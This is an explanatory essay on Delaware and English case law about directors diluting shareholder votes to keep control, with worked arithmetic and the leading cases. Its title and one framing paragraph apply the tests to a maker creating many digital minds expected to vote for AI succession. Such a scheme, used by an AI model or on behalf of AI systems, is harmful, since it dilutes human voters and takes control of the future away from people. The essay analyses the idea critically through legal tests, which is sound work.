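# Corporate law on diluting shareholder votes to keep control, and what its tests suggest about creating digital minds to vote for AI succession

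## Shares, votes and what new shares do to them

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and in most companies each share carries one vote. Shareholders use those votes to elect the directors, who run the company. Directors can usually issue new shares, which creates new votes, so directors who expect to lose an election can sometimes change the electorate beforehand.

The US state of Delaware has the richest body of law on this manoeuvre. About two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, are incorporated there. Company-law disputes there go first to the Court of Chancery, which specialises in them and sits without a jury. As a court of equity, it can forbid or undo an unfair act even when the person responsible had the legal power to do it. Appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

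### Who decides what

Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a company's board of directors manages the business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. The board sets strategy, hires and dismisses the chief executive, and decides what to buy and sell. Shareholders vote on only a few matters, chiefly electing directors and approving some major transactions such as mergers.

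Directors control property that other people have invested in, so the law places them under fiduciary duties, the duties of someone who manages another's affairs. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its company law, the duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders and to set aside their own interests. A director breaches that duty by selling the company a building at an inflated price, or by taking unreasonable action to keep a seat on the board. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, but courts step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation* also allows a charter to spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

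Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors have met both duties. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest in a decision, and the board makes it in good faith and with due care, a judge will leave it alone even if it turns out badly. A board that buys a gold mine after proper study and finds no gold has lost the shareholders' money without breaching any duty. The reasoning is that shareholders want directors to take risks, and directors who expected to answer in court for every failed venture would take too few.

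### How shareholders replace directors

The business judgment rule gives a shareholder who thinks the board is incompetent, but not disloyal, very little to sue over. The shareholder can instead try to elect other directors. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provides for an annual meeting at which shareholders elect directors. If the board doesn't hold the meeting within thirty days after the appointed date, or sets no date and thirteen months pass without a meeting, any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order one. By default, the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority.

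Few shareholders of a large company attend its meeting. Most who vote do so by proxy, authorising another person to cast their votes. In a proxy contest, a challenger puts up rival candidates and competes with the sitting directors for these authorisations. Unless the charter forbids it, shareholders can also act by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. Holders of enough shares to pass the measure at a fully attended meeting sign a document stating their decision, and their signatures must reach the company within sixty days of the first one delivered.

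Some companies slow this process with a staggered board, which divides the directors into two or three classes whose terms end in different years. On a board of nine with three classes, a challenger who wins every seat up for election at one annual meeting has only three directors, and must win again a year later to have a majority. Holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove any director without giving a reason, but removing members of a staggered board before their terms end requires cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. Lawyers call it a contest for control when someone tries to replace the board in any of these ways or bids to take over the company.

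### The arithmetic of voting dilution

A Delaware charter fixes the total number of shares a company may issue, and companies commonly leave part of that total unissued. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, the directors may issue the remainder at any time. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 161*, a note in an online casebook for law students, points out that they don't need shareholder approval. The directors also set the price and may accept cash, property or any other benefit to the company as payment. Under the statute, their judgment of what the payment is worth is conclusive unless there is actual fraud. Existing shareholders have no right to buy a proportionate part of the new issue (a pre-emptive right) unless the charter grants one.

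Suppose that a company has N votes outstanding and that one shareholder holds v of them. The holder's fraction of the vote is v/N. If the company now issues m new shares to other people, with one vote each, the fraction becomes

v / (N + m).

The holder still has v votes, but the total has grown. This fall in a holder's share of the votes is voting dilution.

A holder with 55 votes out of 100 can choose every director who comes up for election. If ten new shares go to others, the holder has 55 votes out of 110, exactly half. The holder can no longer win against united opposition, and a tie leaves the current directors in office, because a Delaware director stays on until a successor wins election. An eleventh new share reduces the holder to 55 votes out of 111, or 49.5 per cent, and the other shareholders can outvote the holder with their 56 votes if they act together. In general, a majority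 holder with v votes out of N drops to exactly half when others receive m = 2v − N new shares, and below half with one share more. A few new shares can therefore end a thin majority. A holder with 51 votes out of 100 falls below half after only three. With a pre-emptive right, the 55-vote holder could have bought six of the eleven new shares and kept 61 votes out of 111, just under 55 per cent.

The formula measures how much voting power the holder loses, but the directors' gain depends on who receives the shares. Eleven shares sold on the open market would dilute the holder just as much, but some of the buyers might side with the holder. The same shares help the board far more if they go to a friendly holder, someone the directors expect to vote with them. The directors cannot have the company vote the shares itself, because under the Delaware Code, shares that belong to the company, or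 to another company in which it holds a majority of the votes, carry no vote. New shares also need not carry one vote each. If the charter permits, directors can create a new series of shares and set its voting powers themselves, in which case m has to count votes instead of shares.

Whether the diluted holder also loses money depends on the price. Let the 100 original shares be worth $10 each, so that the whole company is worth $1,000. The company sells eleven new shares for cash, and the cash adds to its value:

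| Price of each new share | Value of the company afterwards | Value of the holder's 55 shares | Holder's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new shares | $1,000 | $550.00 | 55.0% |
| $5 | $1,055 | $522.75 | 49.5% |
| $10 | $1,110 | $550.00 | 49.5% |
| $20 | $1,220 | $604.50 | 49.5% |

If V is the value of the company before the sale and p the price of each new share, each share is worth (V + mp)/(N + m) afterwards. That equals the old value, V/N, exactly when p = V/N. A fair price therefore protects the value of the holding. But p appears nowhere in the formula for the vote, and no price, however generous, restores the majority. (The table also leaves out whatever extra a buyer would have paid for a block of shares that carried control. The holder loses that premium along with the majority.)

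The Delaware Supreme Court drew the same distinction in a dispute over UIP, a property-services company. Its two shareholders, who each held half the shares, could not agree on directors, so the existing directors stayed in office. One shareholder, Marion Coster, asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, an outsider with authority to break the deadlock. The board responded by selling new shares, amounting to a third of the company, to a senior executive who was also a director. The sale cut Coster's stake from half to a third, so she could no longer block the other side's candidates. The trial judge upheld the sale after finding both the price and the process fair. In *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc*, Seitz (2023) explained for the Supreme Court that a sale at a fair price could still interfere with Coster's vote, so the trial judge had to go back and examine why the board had made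 it. The board eventually won, largely because a custodian would have put the company's main contracts at risk.

### Why the directors' own seats create a conflict

Companies usually issue new shares for reasons unrelated to elections, such as raising money, paying for acquisitions or compensating employees. Every such issue dilutes someone's vote a little. If courts treated all dilution as suspect, they would be supervising ordinary finance, so the business judgment rule normally covers the decision.

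That protection assumes directors have no personal stake in the outcome. Directors who face defeat stand to lose their fees, their position and their say over the company's course, and issuing a few shares to friendly holders may prevent this. Such action, which makes it harder for voters to remove those in control, is called entrenchment. Management can think of diluting a challenger's votes very early. In October 1987 the chief executive of Atlas, a mining company, learned that an investor had bought 9.1 per cent of its shares and was exploring a bid for control. He wrote in his diary that day, "All agree we must dilute these people down". Allen (1988) quoted the entry in his judgment in the litigation that followed, *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation*.

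Directors with a personal stake may still sincerely believe that a challenger would ruin the company. Allen, who then headed the Court of Chancery, found that the Atlas directors sincerely and reasonably believed this, but he did not think their sincerity settled the matter. When directors buy back shares or sell a division, they use a power over the company's property that shareholders have entrusted to them. But when they act to stop shareholders from electing a new board, they are deciding whether they or the shareholders hold power in the company. In Allen's terms, the shareholders are the principal and the board is their agent, and an agent, however honest and competent, cannot have the final word on the limits of his own authority. The argument is especially strong when the board issues new shares, because the agent is then choosing some of his principals.

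Shareholders also have few protections against directors who merely perform badly. Allen counted two: selling their shares and voting for someone else. Heavy selling may lower the share price and so give managers a reason to improve, but shareholders who sell must accept a price that already reflects the management they object to. If the board can cancel out their votes by issuing shares, selling is their only option.

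Allen argued that shareholders' right to vote, the shareholder franchise, matters even in companies where nobody ever contests an election. Directors control enormous amounts of property that they do not own, and in the theory of company law they are entitled to do so because the shareholders elected them and can replace them. Allen acknowledged a long tradition of dismissing the vote, and cited the legal scholar Adolf Berle, who had compared the shareholders' meeting to the ceremonies with the mace in the House of Lords. Allen thought that new institutional investors might be making the vote less of a formality, but his argument did not depend on this. Delaware judges had already acted on a similar concern for the franchise, and Allen cited decisions going back to 1953 in which they invalidated shares that a board had issued mainly to dilute a large holder's votes.

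A similar problem could arise outside companies if digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, existed and had the right to vote. Their maker, the person or organisation that decides to create them, might create a great many because it expects them to vote for AI succession, the handing of control over the future from humanity to AI systems. If m new votes were added to the existing N, the share of a voter with v votes would fall from v/N to v/(N + m), as a shareholder's does when a company issues new shares. Courts have developed tests for directors who issue shares to win a vote, and these may also help to judge a maker who creates voters for the same purpose.

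## Which test a Delaware court applies

When a shareholder sues over new shares or new board seats, the judge first chooses a standard of review, which sets how closely the court examines what the directors did. This choice often decides the case because it determines who must prove what. Under the business judgment rule, the shareholder must show disloyalty or gross carelessness, and usually fails. Under entire fairness, the strictest general test, the directors must prove that the transaction's price and process were both fair.

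Neither test suits a board that interferes with an election honestly and at a fair price, because such a board might pass both and still have taken the choice of directors away from the shareholders. Delaware judges developed three tests that bear on this problem, in 1971, 1985 and 1988. They spent decades working out how the three fit together, and merged them in 2023.

### Schnell: a legal act can still be unfair

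In 1971 a group of shareholders in Chris-Craft Industries, dissatisfied with its recent performance, began a proxy contest to replace the management. According to StudyBuddy Pro's *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc*, a summary for law students, the directors met on 18 October and amended the bylaws, the company's internal rules, to hold the annual meeting earlier. Another StudyBuddy Pro summary gives the old date as 11 January 1972 and the new one as 8 December 1971. This left the challengers 51 days from the amendment to collect votes, instead of 85. The directors also moved the meeting to a more remote place.

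The directors' only real defence was that neither Delaware's statute nor the company's bylaws forbade any of this. The Court of Chancery accepted this defence, but the Delaware Supreme Court rejected it. Justice Herrmann held that the directors were using the company's procedures to keep themselves in office and obstruct a legitimate challenge. He wrote that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". The court ordered the directors to restore the original date.

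Legality was no defence because fiduciary duties also limit the purposes for which directors may use their legal powers. A later case, *Lerman v. Diagnostic Data* (1980), shows why this second check is useful. A bylaw required 70 days' notice from anyone who wanted to nominate rival candidates, and the board announced the annual meeting only 63 days ahead. Each step was permissible by itself, but together they made a challenge impossible, and the court refused to allow the combination.

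Judges have used *Schnell* sparingly, because directors would be unsure what the law was if courts often overrode lawful acts as unfair. In his 2023 judgment in the UIP case, Seitz limited it to cases where a board acts within its legal powers but interferes with shareholder voting for selfish reasons. A shareholder who could not prove selfishness therefore needed another ground for challenging the board.

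### Unocal: a real threat and a reasonable response

The Delaware Supreme Court set out a more general test in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), which concerned an oil company that had fought off a hostile bid by buying back some of its own shares. Directors may have good reason to resist a takeover bid, because the price is too low or the terms frighten shareholders into selling. But they also stand to lose their seats if the bid succeeds, and the court thought there was always a danger that they were acting for themselves.

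The court therefore applied enhanced scrutiny. The directors had to show that they had reasonable grounds for believing that the company's policy and effectiveness were in danger, and that their response was reasonable in relation to that threat. This test is stricter than the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted properly, but it does not require them to prove entire fairness. A judge applying it examines the substance of the directors' actions as well as their honesty.

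In *Unitrin v. American General* (1995), the Delaware Supreme Court made the second question more definite. A defensive measure fails if it is coercive, meaning it pushes shareholders to vote a particular way for reasons other than the merits, or preclusive, meaning it makes victory realistically unattainable for the other side. A measure that is neither must still fall within a range of reasonable responses. Because more than one response can be reasonable, a judge may uphold a measure he or she would not have chosen.

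A sincere board that overreacts can fail *Unocal* even though it would pass *Schnell*. In *Unocal*, the directors defended the company by spending its money. Three years later, the Court of Chancery had to decide whether the same test was enough when directors defended a company by changing the result of a vote.

### Blasius: a sincere board that blocked a vote

Blasius Industries began buying shares in Atlas, the mining company, in July 1987, using part of the $60 million it had raised by selling junk bonds (high-interest debt issued by risky borrowers). By the end of October it held 9.1 per cent and was the largest shareholder. Atlas had recently sold three of its five divisions to concentrate on gold. In December the two men who controlled Blasius proposed a much more drastic change, in which Atlas would borrow heavily, sell its remaining non-mining businesses, and pay its shareholders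 at least $35 million in cash and $125 million in new Atlas debt. Atlas's management responded coolly and put off further meetings.

On 30 December Blasius began a consent solicitation, a campaign to collect signed written consents from a majority, by delivering its own consent to Atlas. The consent proposed to recommend a restructuring to the board, enlarge the board from seven seats to the charter maximum of fifteen, and elect eight named people to the new seats. Atlas had a staggered board, so Blasius could not quickly vote out the seven existing directors, but the eight new directors would outvote them.

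The board met by telephone the next day. It enlarged itself from seven seats to nine and appointed John Devaney, the company's chief financial officer, and Harry Winters, an expert in mining economics. Since the charter did not allow more than fifteen directors, the two appointments changed what Blasius could win:

| | Before 31 December | After 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Directors in office | 7 | 9 |
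| Seats still available under the maximum of 15 | 8 | 6 |
| Most seats Blasius could win by consents | 8 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

A majority of the fifteen seats was eight, so with only six, Blasius could no longer take control in one step, even if most shareholders supported it. It would have to win again at a later election.

Allen concluded that the directors' main aim was to prevent shareholders from electing a new majority. The directors told the court that they were carrying out an older plan to strengthen the board. The chief executive had sounded out Winters in 1986, and Allen thought both appointees were sensible choices. But the directors did not wait for the regular board meeting a week later, even though everyone agreed that Blasius could not finish collecting consents before then. They hurried because their lawyer feared that a court might forbid the appointments if they waited.

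He also had to decide why they wanted to prevent it. If the policy dispute had been a pretext for keeping power, *Schnell* would have settled the case. But Allen accepted that their fears for Atlas were sincere and reasonable. A week after the appointments, the investment bank Goldman Sachs advised them that under the plan Atlas would be unable to service its debts, its shares would have little or no value, and the new debt might be worth only 20 to 30 per cent of its face value. Allen was inclined to think the proposal unsound.

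The directors argued that these findings of good faith and care should decide the case in their favour. They also claimed to have no conflict of interest, since the Blasius plan would add eight directors and leave the existing seven in place. Allen rejected their argument because he saw the case as a dispute about whether they had the authority to act, and a good motive could not give them that authority. He held that they had unintentionally breached their duty of loyalty, which he admitted was an unusual idea, and set the appointments aside.

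#### Why Allen refused an automatic rule

Blasius wanted the court to hold that any board action taken mainly to defeat a shareholder vote is invalid, whatever the reason. Allen acknowledged that two earlier decisions about dilutive share issues could support such a rule. It would protect the vote more strongly than any alternative, and it would be comparatively clear, although courts would still have to decide the board's purpose before applying it. He objected that no judge could foresee every situation in which a board might act this way.

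In his example, a bidder privately buys 25 per cent of a company and then offers the public a low price for another 26 per cent. It warns that anyone who does not sell may later receive only junk bonds worth no more than the cash on offer. Shareholders might accept the low price for fear of getting something worse. Just as the bidder is about to reach 51 per cent, the board finds a second buyer who will pay materially more, in cash, for every share. The bidder could use its majority to block that sale. The board can prevent this only by issuing the second buyer enough new shares to bring the bidder below half. The board would plainly be acting to dilute a majority holder, but it would be doing so to get all the shareholders a better price.

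Allen did not say how he would decide that case, but he thought it close enough to show that a flat prohibition might be too broad. He therefore drew on two Chancery decisions from 1987 and required directors to prove a compelling justification if their board had acted for the primary purpose of thwarting a vote.

#### Why "we know better" was not a justification

The Atlas board could not meet that burden. A 9 per cent shareholder was asking the others for their support, and the board had time to do the same. This was unlike Allen's example, in which a powerful shareholder forces a bad bargain on the others. The only justification left was that the directors understood the company's interests better than the shareholders did.

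Allen accepted that directors often know better. He considered this irrelevant to who should be a director, because in his words company law "does not create Platonic masters", a reference to the philosopher-rulers of Plato's *Republic*. Besides, almost every board that faces a challenger believes that it is the better choice, so if that belief counted as a justification, almost every board would have one. The Atlas directors were free to spend the company's money on explaining why the plan was dangerous. If a majority still disagreed after hearing the explanation, it was entitled to have its way.

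Persuading shareholders turned out to be just about enough to defeat Blasius's proposals. Each needed 1,486,293 consents, and the independent tellers found each about 45,000 short, or roughly 1.5 per cent of all the shares. That result depended on a disputed method of matching consents with later revocations, without which every proposal would have passed by a very small margin. Allen corrected several errors in the count but upheld the result. The directors therefore kept control of Atlas, even though they lost their two appointments.

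### How the label came to decide the case

Allen had allowed boards to justify themselves, but few succeeded. Seitz later observed that once a judge required a compelling justification, the outcome was mostly settled. In *Chesapeake Corporation v. Shore*, Strine (2000) compared the test's severity to that of the test American courts apply to laws that classify people by race. He thought that deciding whether *Blasius* applied came close to deciding the case. The Delaware Supreme Court had acknowledged in 1996 that the burden was onerous and that judges therefore seldom imposed it.

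The parties therefore fought over whether the board's primary purpose had been to defeat the vote. This was fairly easy to decide in *Blasius*, since nobody disputed that the new seats would stop shareholders from electing a majority of the board. Most interference is less direct. In *Stahl v. Apple Bancorp* (1990), a board postponed an annual meeting for which it had not yet set a date. In *Kidsco v. Dinsmore* (1995), directors changed a bylaw to gain 25 more days before they had to hold a meeting called by a hostile bidder, so that shareholders could first vote on a merger the board preferred. In *H.F. Ahmanson v. Great Western* (1997), the delay was 50 days. Each time, the Court of Chancery declined to apply *Blasius*, largely because shareholders would still get an effective vote.

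Strine, then one of that court's judges, objected that this put the inquiry in the wrong order. A standard of review is supposed to guide how a judge examines the facts. But directors rarely confess to an improper purpose, so the best evidence of what they intended is often what their action did. Before deciding whether *Blasius* applied, a judge had to work out how far the measure impeded the vote and what legitimate reasons there were for it. By then the judge had answered most of the questions that decide the case. In *Kidsco*, for instance, the court found that the delay had a legitimate purpose and left the vote open. That finding meant *Blasius* did not apply, and it then satisfied *Unocal* as well.

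The Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, published a similar criticism, saying that the required justification was too strict and its relation to *Unocal* unclear. Some judges avoided this strictness in another way, by accepting weaker justifications as compelling. In *Mercier v. Inter-Tel* (2007), the Court of Chancery mainly asked whether the board's means reasonably fit its ends, and found that a board that passed this test also had a compelling justification.

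Seitz concluded that the standard had proved unworkable. Debevoise's *Delaware Clarifies Standard for Reviewing Board Interference with Election Contests* (2023), a law firm's commentary on his judgment, notes that the outcome could not have been quite so fixed, since the trial judge had found that the UIP board met the standard. That is a fair point about the wording, but it does little to defend the original test, because the trial judge had used the softened version, under which "compelling" meant a closer fit between means and ends than "reasonable" did. Boards began to pass once judges had turned the test into something close to *Unocal*.

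### How the courts merged the tests

The Delaware Supreme Court began to bring the two lines of cases together in *Stroud v. Grace* (1992). It observed that a bidder often makes an offer for a company's shares and starts a proxy contest at the same time, so the board's response raises both issues. The court said the two tests were not mutually exclusive, because both deal with the conflict of interest that arises when directors restrict a vote. It said courts should apply *Unocal* to any defensive measure that touches on control, and give special weight to shareholders' right to vote. A measure that deliberately disenfranchised shareholders would still need a compelling justification.

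That left lawyers unsure when the extra requirement applied. *Unitrin*, three years later, added to the uncertainty. The board had begun a share buyback that could have raised its members' holding to as much as 28 per cent during a proxy contest. The Supreme Court discussed protecting the shareholder vote at length, but reversed a ruling against the buyback without requiring a compelling justification.

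#### Chesapeake v. Shore

Strine confronted the problem in a dispute between two packaging companies, Chesapeake and Shorewood, each of which wanted to buy the other. Chesapeake offered 40 per cent more than the market price for Shorewood's shares, but Shorewood's board opposed the offer. To succeed, Chesapeake needed Shorewood's shareholders to amend the bylaws, abolish the staggered board and elect new directors. The existing directors responded by adopting a bylaw that raised the vote needed for future amendments from a simple majority to two-thirds of all outstanding shares.

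Shorewood's management controlled nearly 24 per cent of the shares. On the working assumption that 90 per cent of the shares would vote, the other holders would have about 66 per cent, just short of the required two-thirds even if they were unanimous. Shortly before the trial the board lowered the requirement to 60 per cent, which made a Chesapeake victory mathematically possible. But Chesapeake would then have needed about 60 of every 66 votes cast by outsiders, or 91 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent under the old simple majority.

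The board claimed to be protecting shareholders from a low price and from confusion. Strine considered the price a modest threat that the board's other defences already dealt with, and found no legitimate risk of confusion. The directors had not considered whether a challenger could realistically reach 60 per cent. He found that they had acted primarily to make themselves harder to unseat, and struck down the bylaw under both *Unocal* and *Blasius*.

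The two results agreed, which supported Strine's larger argument that a judge who applied *Unocal* while watching closely for electoral manipulation would reach the right answer without first deciding whether *Blasius* applied. Strine wanted judges to be just as careful when directors were sincere but their measures were preclusive or coercive. This would preserve Allen's main insight, that honesty is not enough, in a test that boards could sometimes pass.

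#### MM Companies v. Liquid Audio

The Supreme Court agreed with him only in part in 2003. Caddell's *MM Companies, Inc. v. Liquid Audio, Inc* recounts that MM had been trying to take over Liquid Audio since October 2001, and that the directors had rejected its offer of $3 a share. Liquid Audio had a staggered board of five, with two seats up for election in 2002. MM nominated candidates for both. When they looked likely to win, the board added two seats and filled them.

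Expanding the board from five seats to seven meant that two directors would need two more votes for a majority instead of one. Shareholders could still elect MM's candidates, but those candidates would have less influence. The Delaware Supreme Court found that the board had acted for the primary purpose of impeding an effective vote, and reversed the lower court's decision, which had favoured the board.

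The court said it was applying *Blasius* within *Unocal*. If a board's primary purpose was to interfere with a contested election, the board had to show a compelling justification before the judge would consider whether the measure was reasonable and proportionate. This settled how to combine the two tests, which *Stroud* had left open. The practical difficulty remained because the outcome still depended on an early finding about primary purpose, and a board that lost on that point still faced a requirement that almost no board could meet.

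### The 2023 test

In *Coster v. UIP*, the Supreme Court finally did away with the separate stages. Seitz held that the concerns behind *Schnell* and *Blasius* could be folded into enhanced scrutiny. The resulting test applies when a shareholder challenges board action that interferes with an election of directors, or with a shareholder vote in a contest for control. The burden of proof is on the board, which must show that:

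- something threatened an important interest of the company, or its chance of gaining a significant benefit;
- the threat was real and not a pretext;
- the directors' motives were proper, and not selfish or disloyal;
- the response was reasonable in relation to the threat, and went no further than was necessary to counter it;
- the response was neither preclusive nor coercive, so that it did not deprive shareholders of a vote or pressure them to vote a particular way.

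Seitz added that a board cannot establish a threat by claiming to know what is best for the shareholders, so Allen's answer to the Atlas directors is now part of the test.

The requirement of proper motives covers what *Schnell* covered. The limits on the response cover what *Blasius* covered, because they bind even a board whose motives are proper. The important change is that the shareholder no longer has to prove first that the board's primary purpose was to thwart the vote, as *Blasius* required. Now the shareholder only has to show that the board interfered with the vote, and the directors must then explain why. Their purpose still matters, but a mixed or uncertain purpose no longer keeps a case out of the stricter test.

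As written, the new test is also stricter than ordinary enhanced scrutiny. *Unitrin* allowed directors any response within a reasonable range, while Seitz allowed only what is necessary to meet the threat. The test also applies separately from other standards, so a board that proves entire fairness must still pass it, as the UIP case had already shown.

### When the test does not apply

The business judgment rule generally protects a board that acts on a clear day, when no contest for control is under way or in sight. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *Court Permits “Do-Over” for Non-Compliant Nomination Notice under Company’s Advance Notice Bylaw*, point out that this holds even if the measure is defensive. Seitz remarked that the Atlas case would have looked different if the directors had created and filled their two seats on a clear day. A later challenger could still have won no more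 than six of the fifteen seats, but the directors would not have been changing the rules of a contest they already knew about.

A plaintiff can also sue too early. In *Siegel v. Morse* (April 2025), a shareholder of the AES Corporation challenged its advance notice bylaw, which sets what shareholders must disclose, and by when, to nominate directors. The board had adopted the bylaw on a clear day. The plaintiff did not intend to nominate anyone and knew of no other shareholder who did, so the Court of Chancery declined to consider whether the bylaw was unfair. It would review such a rule only in a genuine dispute over its adoption, amendment or application. If a board later uses a rule it adopted on a clear day to reject a challenger's candidates, a court may still examine that decision under the stricter test.

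Courts are also unlikely to undo an act that affects a vote only incidentally. Allen said that if the Atlas board had acted independently of the consent solicitation, a court would very probably have left its decision alone. Directors can keep managing the company while someone is collecting consents, and a board that issues shares to pay for an acquisition it had already planned may dilute a challenger without trying to. But Allen based this exception on the board's purpose, while the 2023 test begins with whether the board interfered with the vote. A future court may have to decide whether an accidental effect counts as interference or just makes the board's action easier to justify.

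It is also unclear whether the test applies to every shareholder vote or only to elections and contests for control. In *Mercier*, the Court of Chancery thought that closer review should be limited to elections and contests for control, because judges have other ways to deal with directors who enrich themselves. Seitz cited this view and used similar language in stating the test, but Weinstein and colleagues consider it an open question whether some of his wording extends the test further. No court has had to settle this, because the main decisions so far have all concerned the election of directors.

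### Whether the merger weakened Blasius

The 2023 test omits the words "compelling justification", which could have made it easier for boards to interfere with elections. The lawyers at Debevoise doubted that much would change. They expected Delaware judges to keep closely scrutinizing anything that infringed shareholders' voting rights, and thought the requirement that a board's response be narrowly limited would restrain boards. But they also thought directors might argue that, because a measure is either preclusive or not, one that makes a challenger's task harder but not impossible is acceptable, even if the board could never have shown a compelling justification for it.

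The Atlas directors could have tried that argument, because their two appointments delayed Blasius, which could still have taken six seats at once and sought the rest later. The argument would probably have failed even under the new wording. Seitz cited the Atlas appointments in discussing measures that preclude a vote. The board would also have had to identify a threat other than the shareholders' bad judgment and explain why campaigning against the plan was not enough. But a court might now uphold a smaller obstacle, put up for a better reason, that it would have struck down under *Blasius*.

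Some practitioners expected judges to pay less attention to directors' motives and more to the objective effects of what they did. Weinstein and colleagues found little sign of this in the decisions up to May 2025. The courts in *Coster*, *Kellner v. AIM* (2024), and *Vejseli v. Duffy* (2025) concentrated on why the directors had acted and whether their reasons withstood scrutiny. Weinstein and colleagues inferred that cases may not turn out very differently than they did under *Blasius*.

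*Vejseli* supports them on the kind of conduct that concerned Allen. The Court of Chancery struck down a board's decision to halve the number of seats up for election just before a proxy contest. It held that the board had no legitimate interest in finding better candidates itself instead of leaving that to the shareholders. But the court applied the same test to the board's refusal of a defective nomination and upheld the refusal. Under *Blasius*, a board usually lost once the judge chose that standard, but a board can now win under the stricter test if it has a real reason and keeps its response narrow, as the UIP directors did. These are only a few decisions, and none directly tests the situation that worried Debevoise, in which a sincere board makes a challenger's victory much harder but still possible.

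## How courts find the purpose of an act

Directors who issue shares during a contest for control almost never admit that they did it to win. They say that the company needed money or that a valued employee deserved a stake, and this is often partly true. A Delaware judge has to decide whether the stated reason is genuine, because a board cannot pass the 2023 test with a pretext. This question matters even more in England, Australia and other countries whose company law descends from English law, because judges there apply the proper purpose rule, under which directors may use a power only for the purposes for which they received it. A board that breaks the rule usually loses, even if it had good reasons for wanting to defeat the other side.

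### Selfishness, aim and what would have happened anyway

Three questions about motive are easily confused. The first is whether the directors acted for themselves, to keep their fees or their position. The second is whether they were trying to change the result of a vote. The third is whether they would have done the same thing if they had never thought about the vote.

Unselfish directors can still try to change a vote, as the Atlas directors did. In *Ex parte Glossop; Re a Company (No 00370 of 1987)*, the English judge Harman warned that directors cannot save a decision just by saying they made it in good faith in the company's interests. A court can undo the decision even if they wanted neither money nor office and honestly believed it was best for the company.

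Trying to change a vote is also different from knowing that the vote will change. This distinction decided *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015) in the UK Supreme Court. Two investors, Eclairs and Glengary, held 39 per cent of JKX, an English oil and gas company, between them. Its board believed that they were secretly working together to take control cheaply. The company's articles (its internal constitution) let the board suspend the votes of shareholders who failed to answer questions about who had an interest in their shares. The board considered the investors' answers false and suspended their votes six days before the June 2013 annual meeting.

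All the directors who took part knew that this would help the board's resolutions to pass. Six of the seven testified about their reasons. The trial judge, Mann, found that one had acted chiefly to obtain the missing information, and that another gave the information and the vote about equal weight. The other four saw keeping the investors from voting as a worthwhile aim in itself. Nobody disputed that they sincerely wanted to help the company, but the power existed to enforce disclosure, so they had misused it. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment in the Supreme Court, accepted that a director may foresee a convenient side effect, and even welcome it enthusiastically, without acting in order to bring it about.

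### What judges look at

Timing is evidence of purpose because an ordinary business need rarely arises in the same week as a challenger. The UIP board sold its new shares after Marion Coster had asked for a custodian and while talks about buying her out were stalled, and the Delaware Supreme Court at first listed this among the signs of an improper motive. But challengers often appear when a company is already in difficulty and short of money, so a real need can coincide with a challenge. Seitz cites *Saba v. BlackRock* (2019), in which the Court of Chancery held that a timeline of events and speculation about bad intent did not prove an improper purpose.

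The choice of buyer can be just as revealing. If a company merely needs cash, any buyer who can pay will do, so a board that approaches only a friendly holder has to explain why, which is harder if the price is low. The UIP board sold a third of the company to Peter Bonnell, the executive, for $41,289.67. It based the price on its own valuation of $123,869 for the whole company, while Coster had presented a valuation of $7.3 million. The trial judge nevertheless found the price fair. She also noted that Bonnell had disagreed with the other shareholder, Steven Schwat, about business decisions and was free to vote against him. The board could have given Schwat outright control by issuing him a single share. Because it didn't, it was easier to believe that the board had reasons other than keeping control.

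A plan that predates the contest supports a board's account, because the directors cannot have invented it in response. The UIP directors had promised Bonnell shares several times, and Coster's late husband had favoured a succession plan that included him. But an old plan may explain what a board did without explaining the timing. The Atlas directors' older plan to strengthen the board did not account for their haste. A sudden departure from the company's habits, such as issuing shares when it has always borrowed, counts against the directors because it suggests that the contest prompted the change.

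Private messages and diaries are valuable because people write them before they know what they will have to prove. The Atlas chief executive's diary entry about diluting Blasius is an example, and in *ATG v. Lane* the court had transcripts of board meetings. Formal minutes deserve more caution because directors often write them with a lawyer's help.

Judges are also suspicious of a reason that first appears in court, because a board cannot have acted for a reason nobody had in mind at the time. The UIP trial judge expressly found that the directors had not made up their reasons afterwards. In *Pell v. Kill* (2016), a board facing a proxy contest cut the number of seats up for election from three to one, and said it did so to save money and work more efficiently. The Court of Chancery accepted neither explanation. In *WNH v. Batzel* (1995), it found that the stated purpose of a dilutive share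 issue was a pretext for defeating a challenge to the directors' control.

### Howard Smith v Ampol

The company's need for money was the main issue in *Smith (Howard) Ltd v Ampol Petroleum Ltd* (1974), a decision of the Privy Council, the London court that at the time heard some appeals from Australia. Ampol and Bulkships together held about 55 per cent of the shares in R. W. Miller (Holdings), known as Millers. On 15 June 1972 Ampol offered $2.27 for each of the remaining shares. A week later Howard Smith announced that it intended to offer $2.50 in cash. The directors of Millers unanimously decided to recommend that shareholders reject Ampol's offer as too low. Ampol and Bulkships then declared that they would act together in running Millers and would not sell to anyone, so Howard Smith could not obtain a majority however much it offered.

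Howard Smith then asked Millers for new shares. On 6 July a majority of the directors agreed to sell it 4.5 million at $2.30 each. That was half as many shares as Millers already had, so each existing holder's percentage fell by a third:

| Holder | Before the issue | After the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Ampol | 29.8% | 19.9% |
| Bulkships | 25.1% | 16.7% |
| Ampol and Bulkships together | 54.9% | 36.6% |
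| Other existing shareholders | 45.1% | 30.1% |
| Howard Smith's new shares | – | 33.3% |

Howard Smith could now win control by buying out the other shareholders. Ampol sued.

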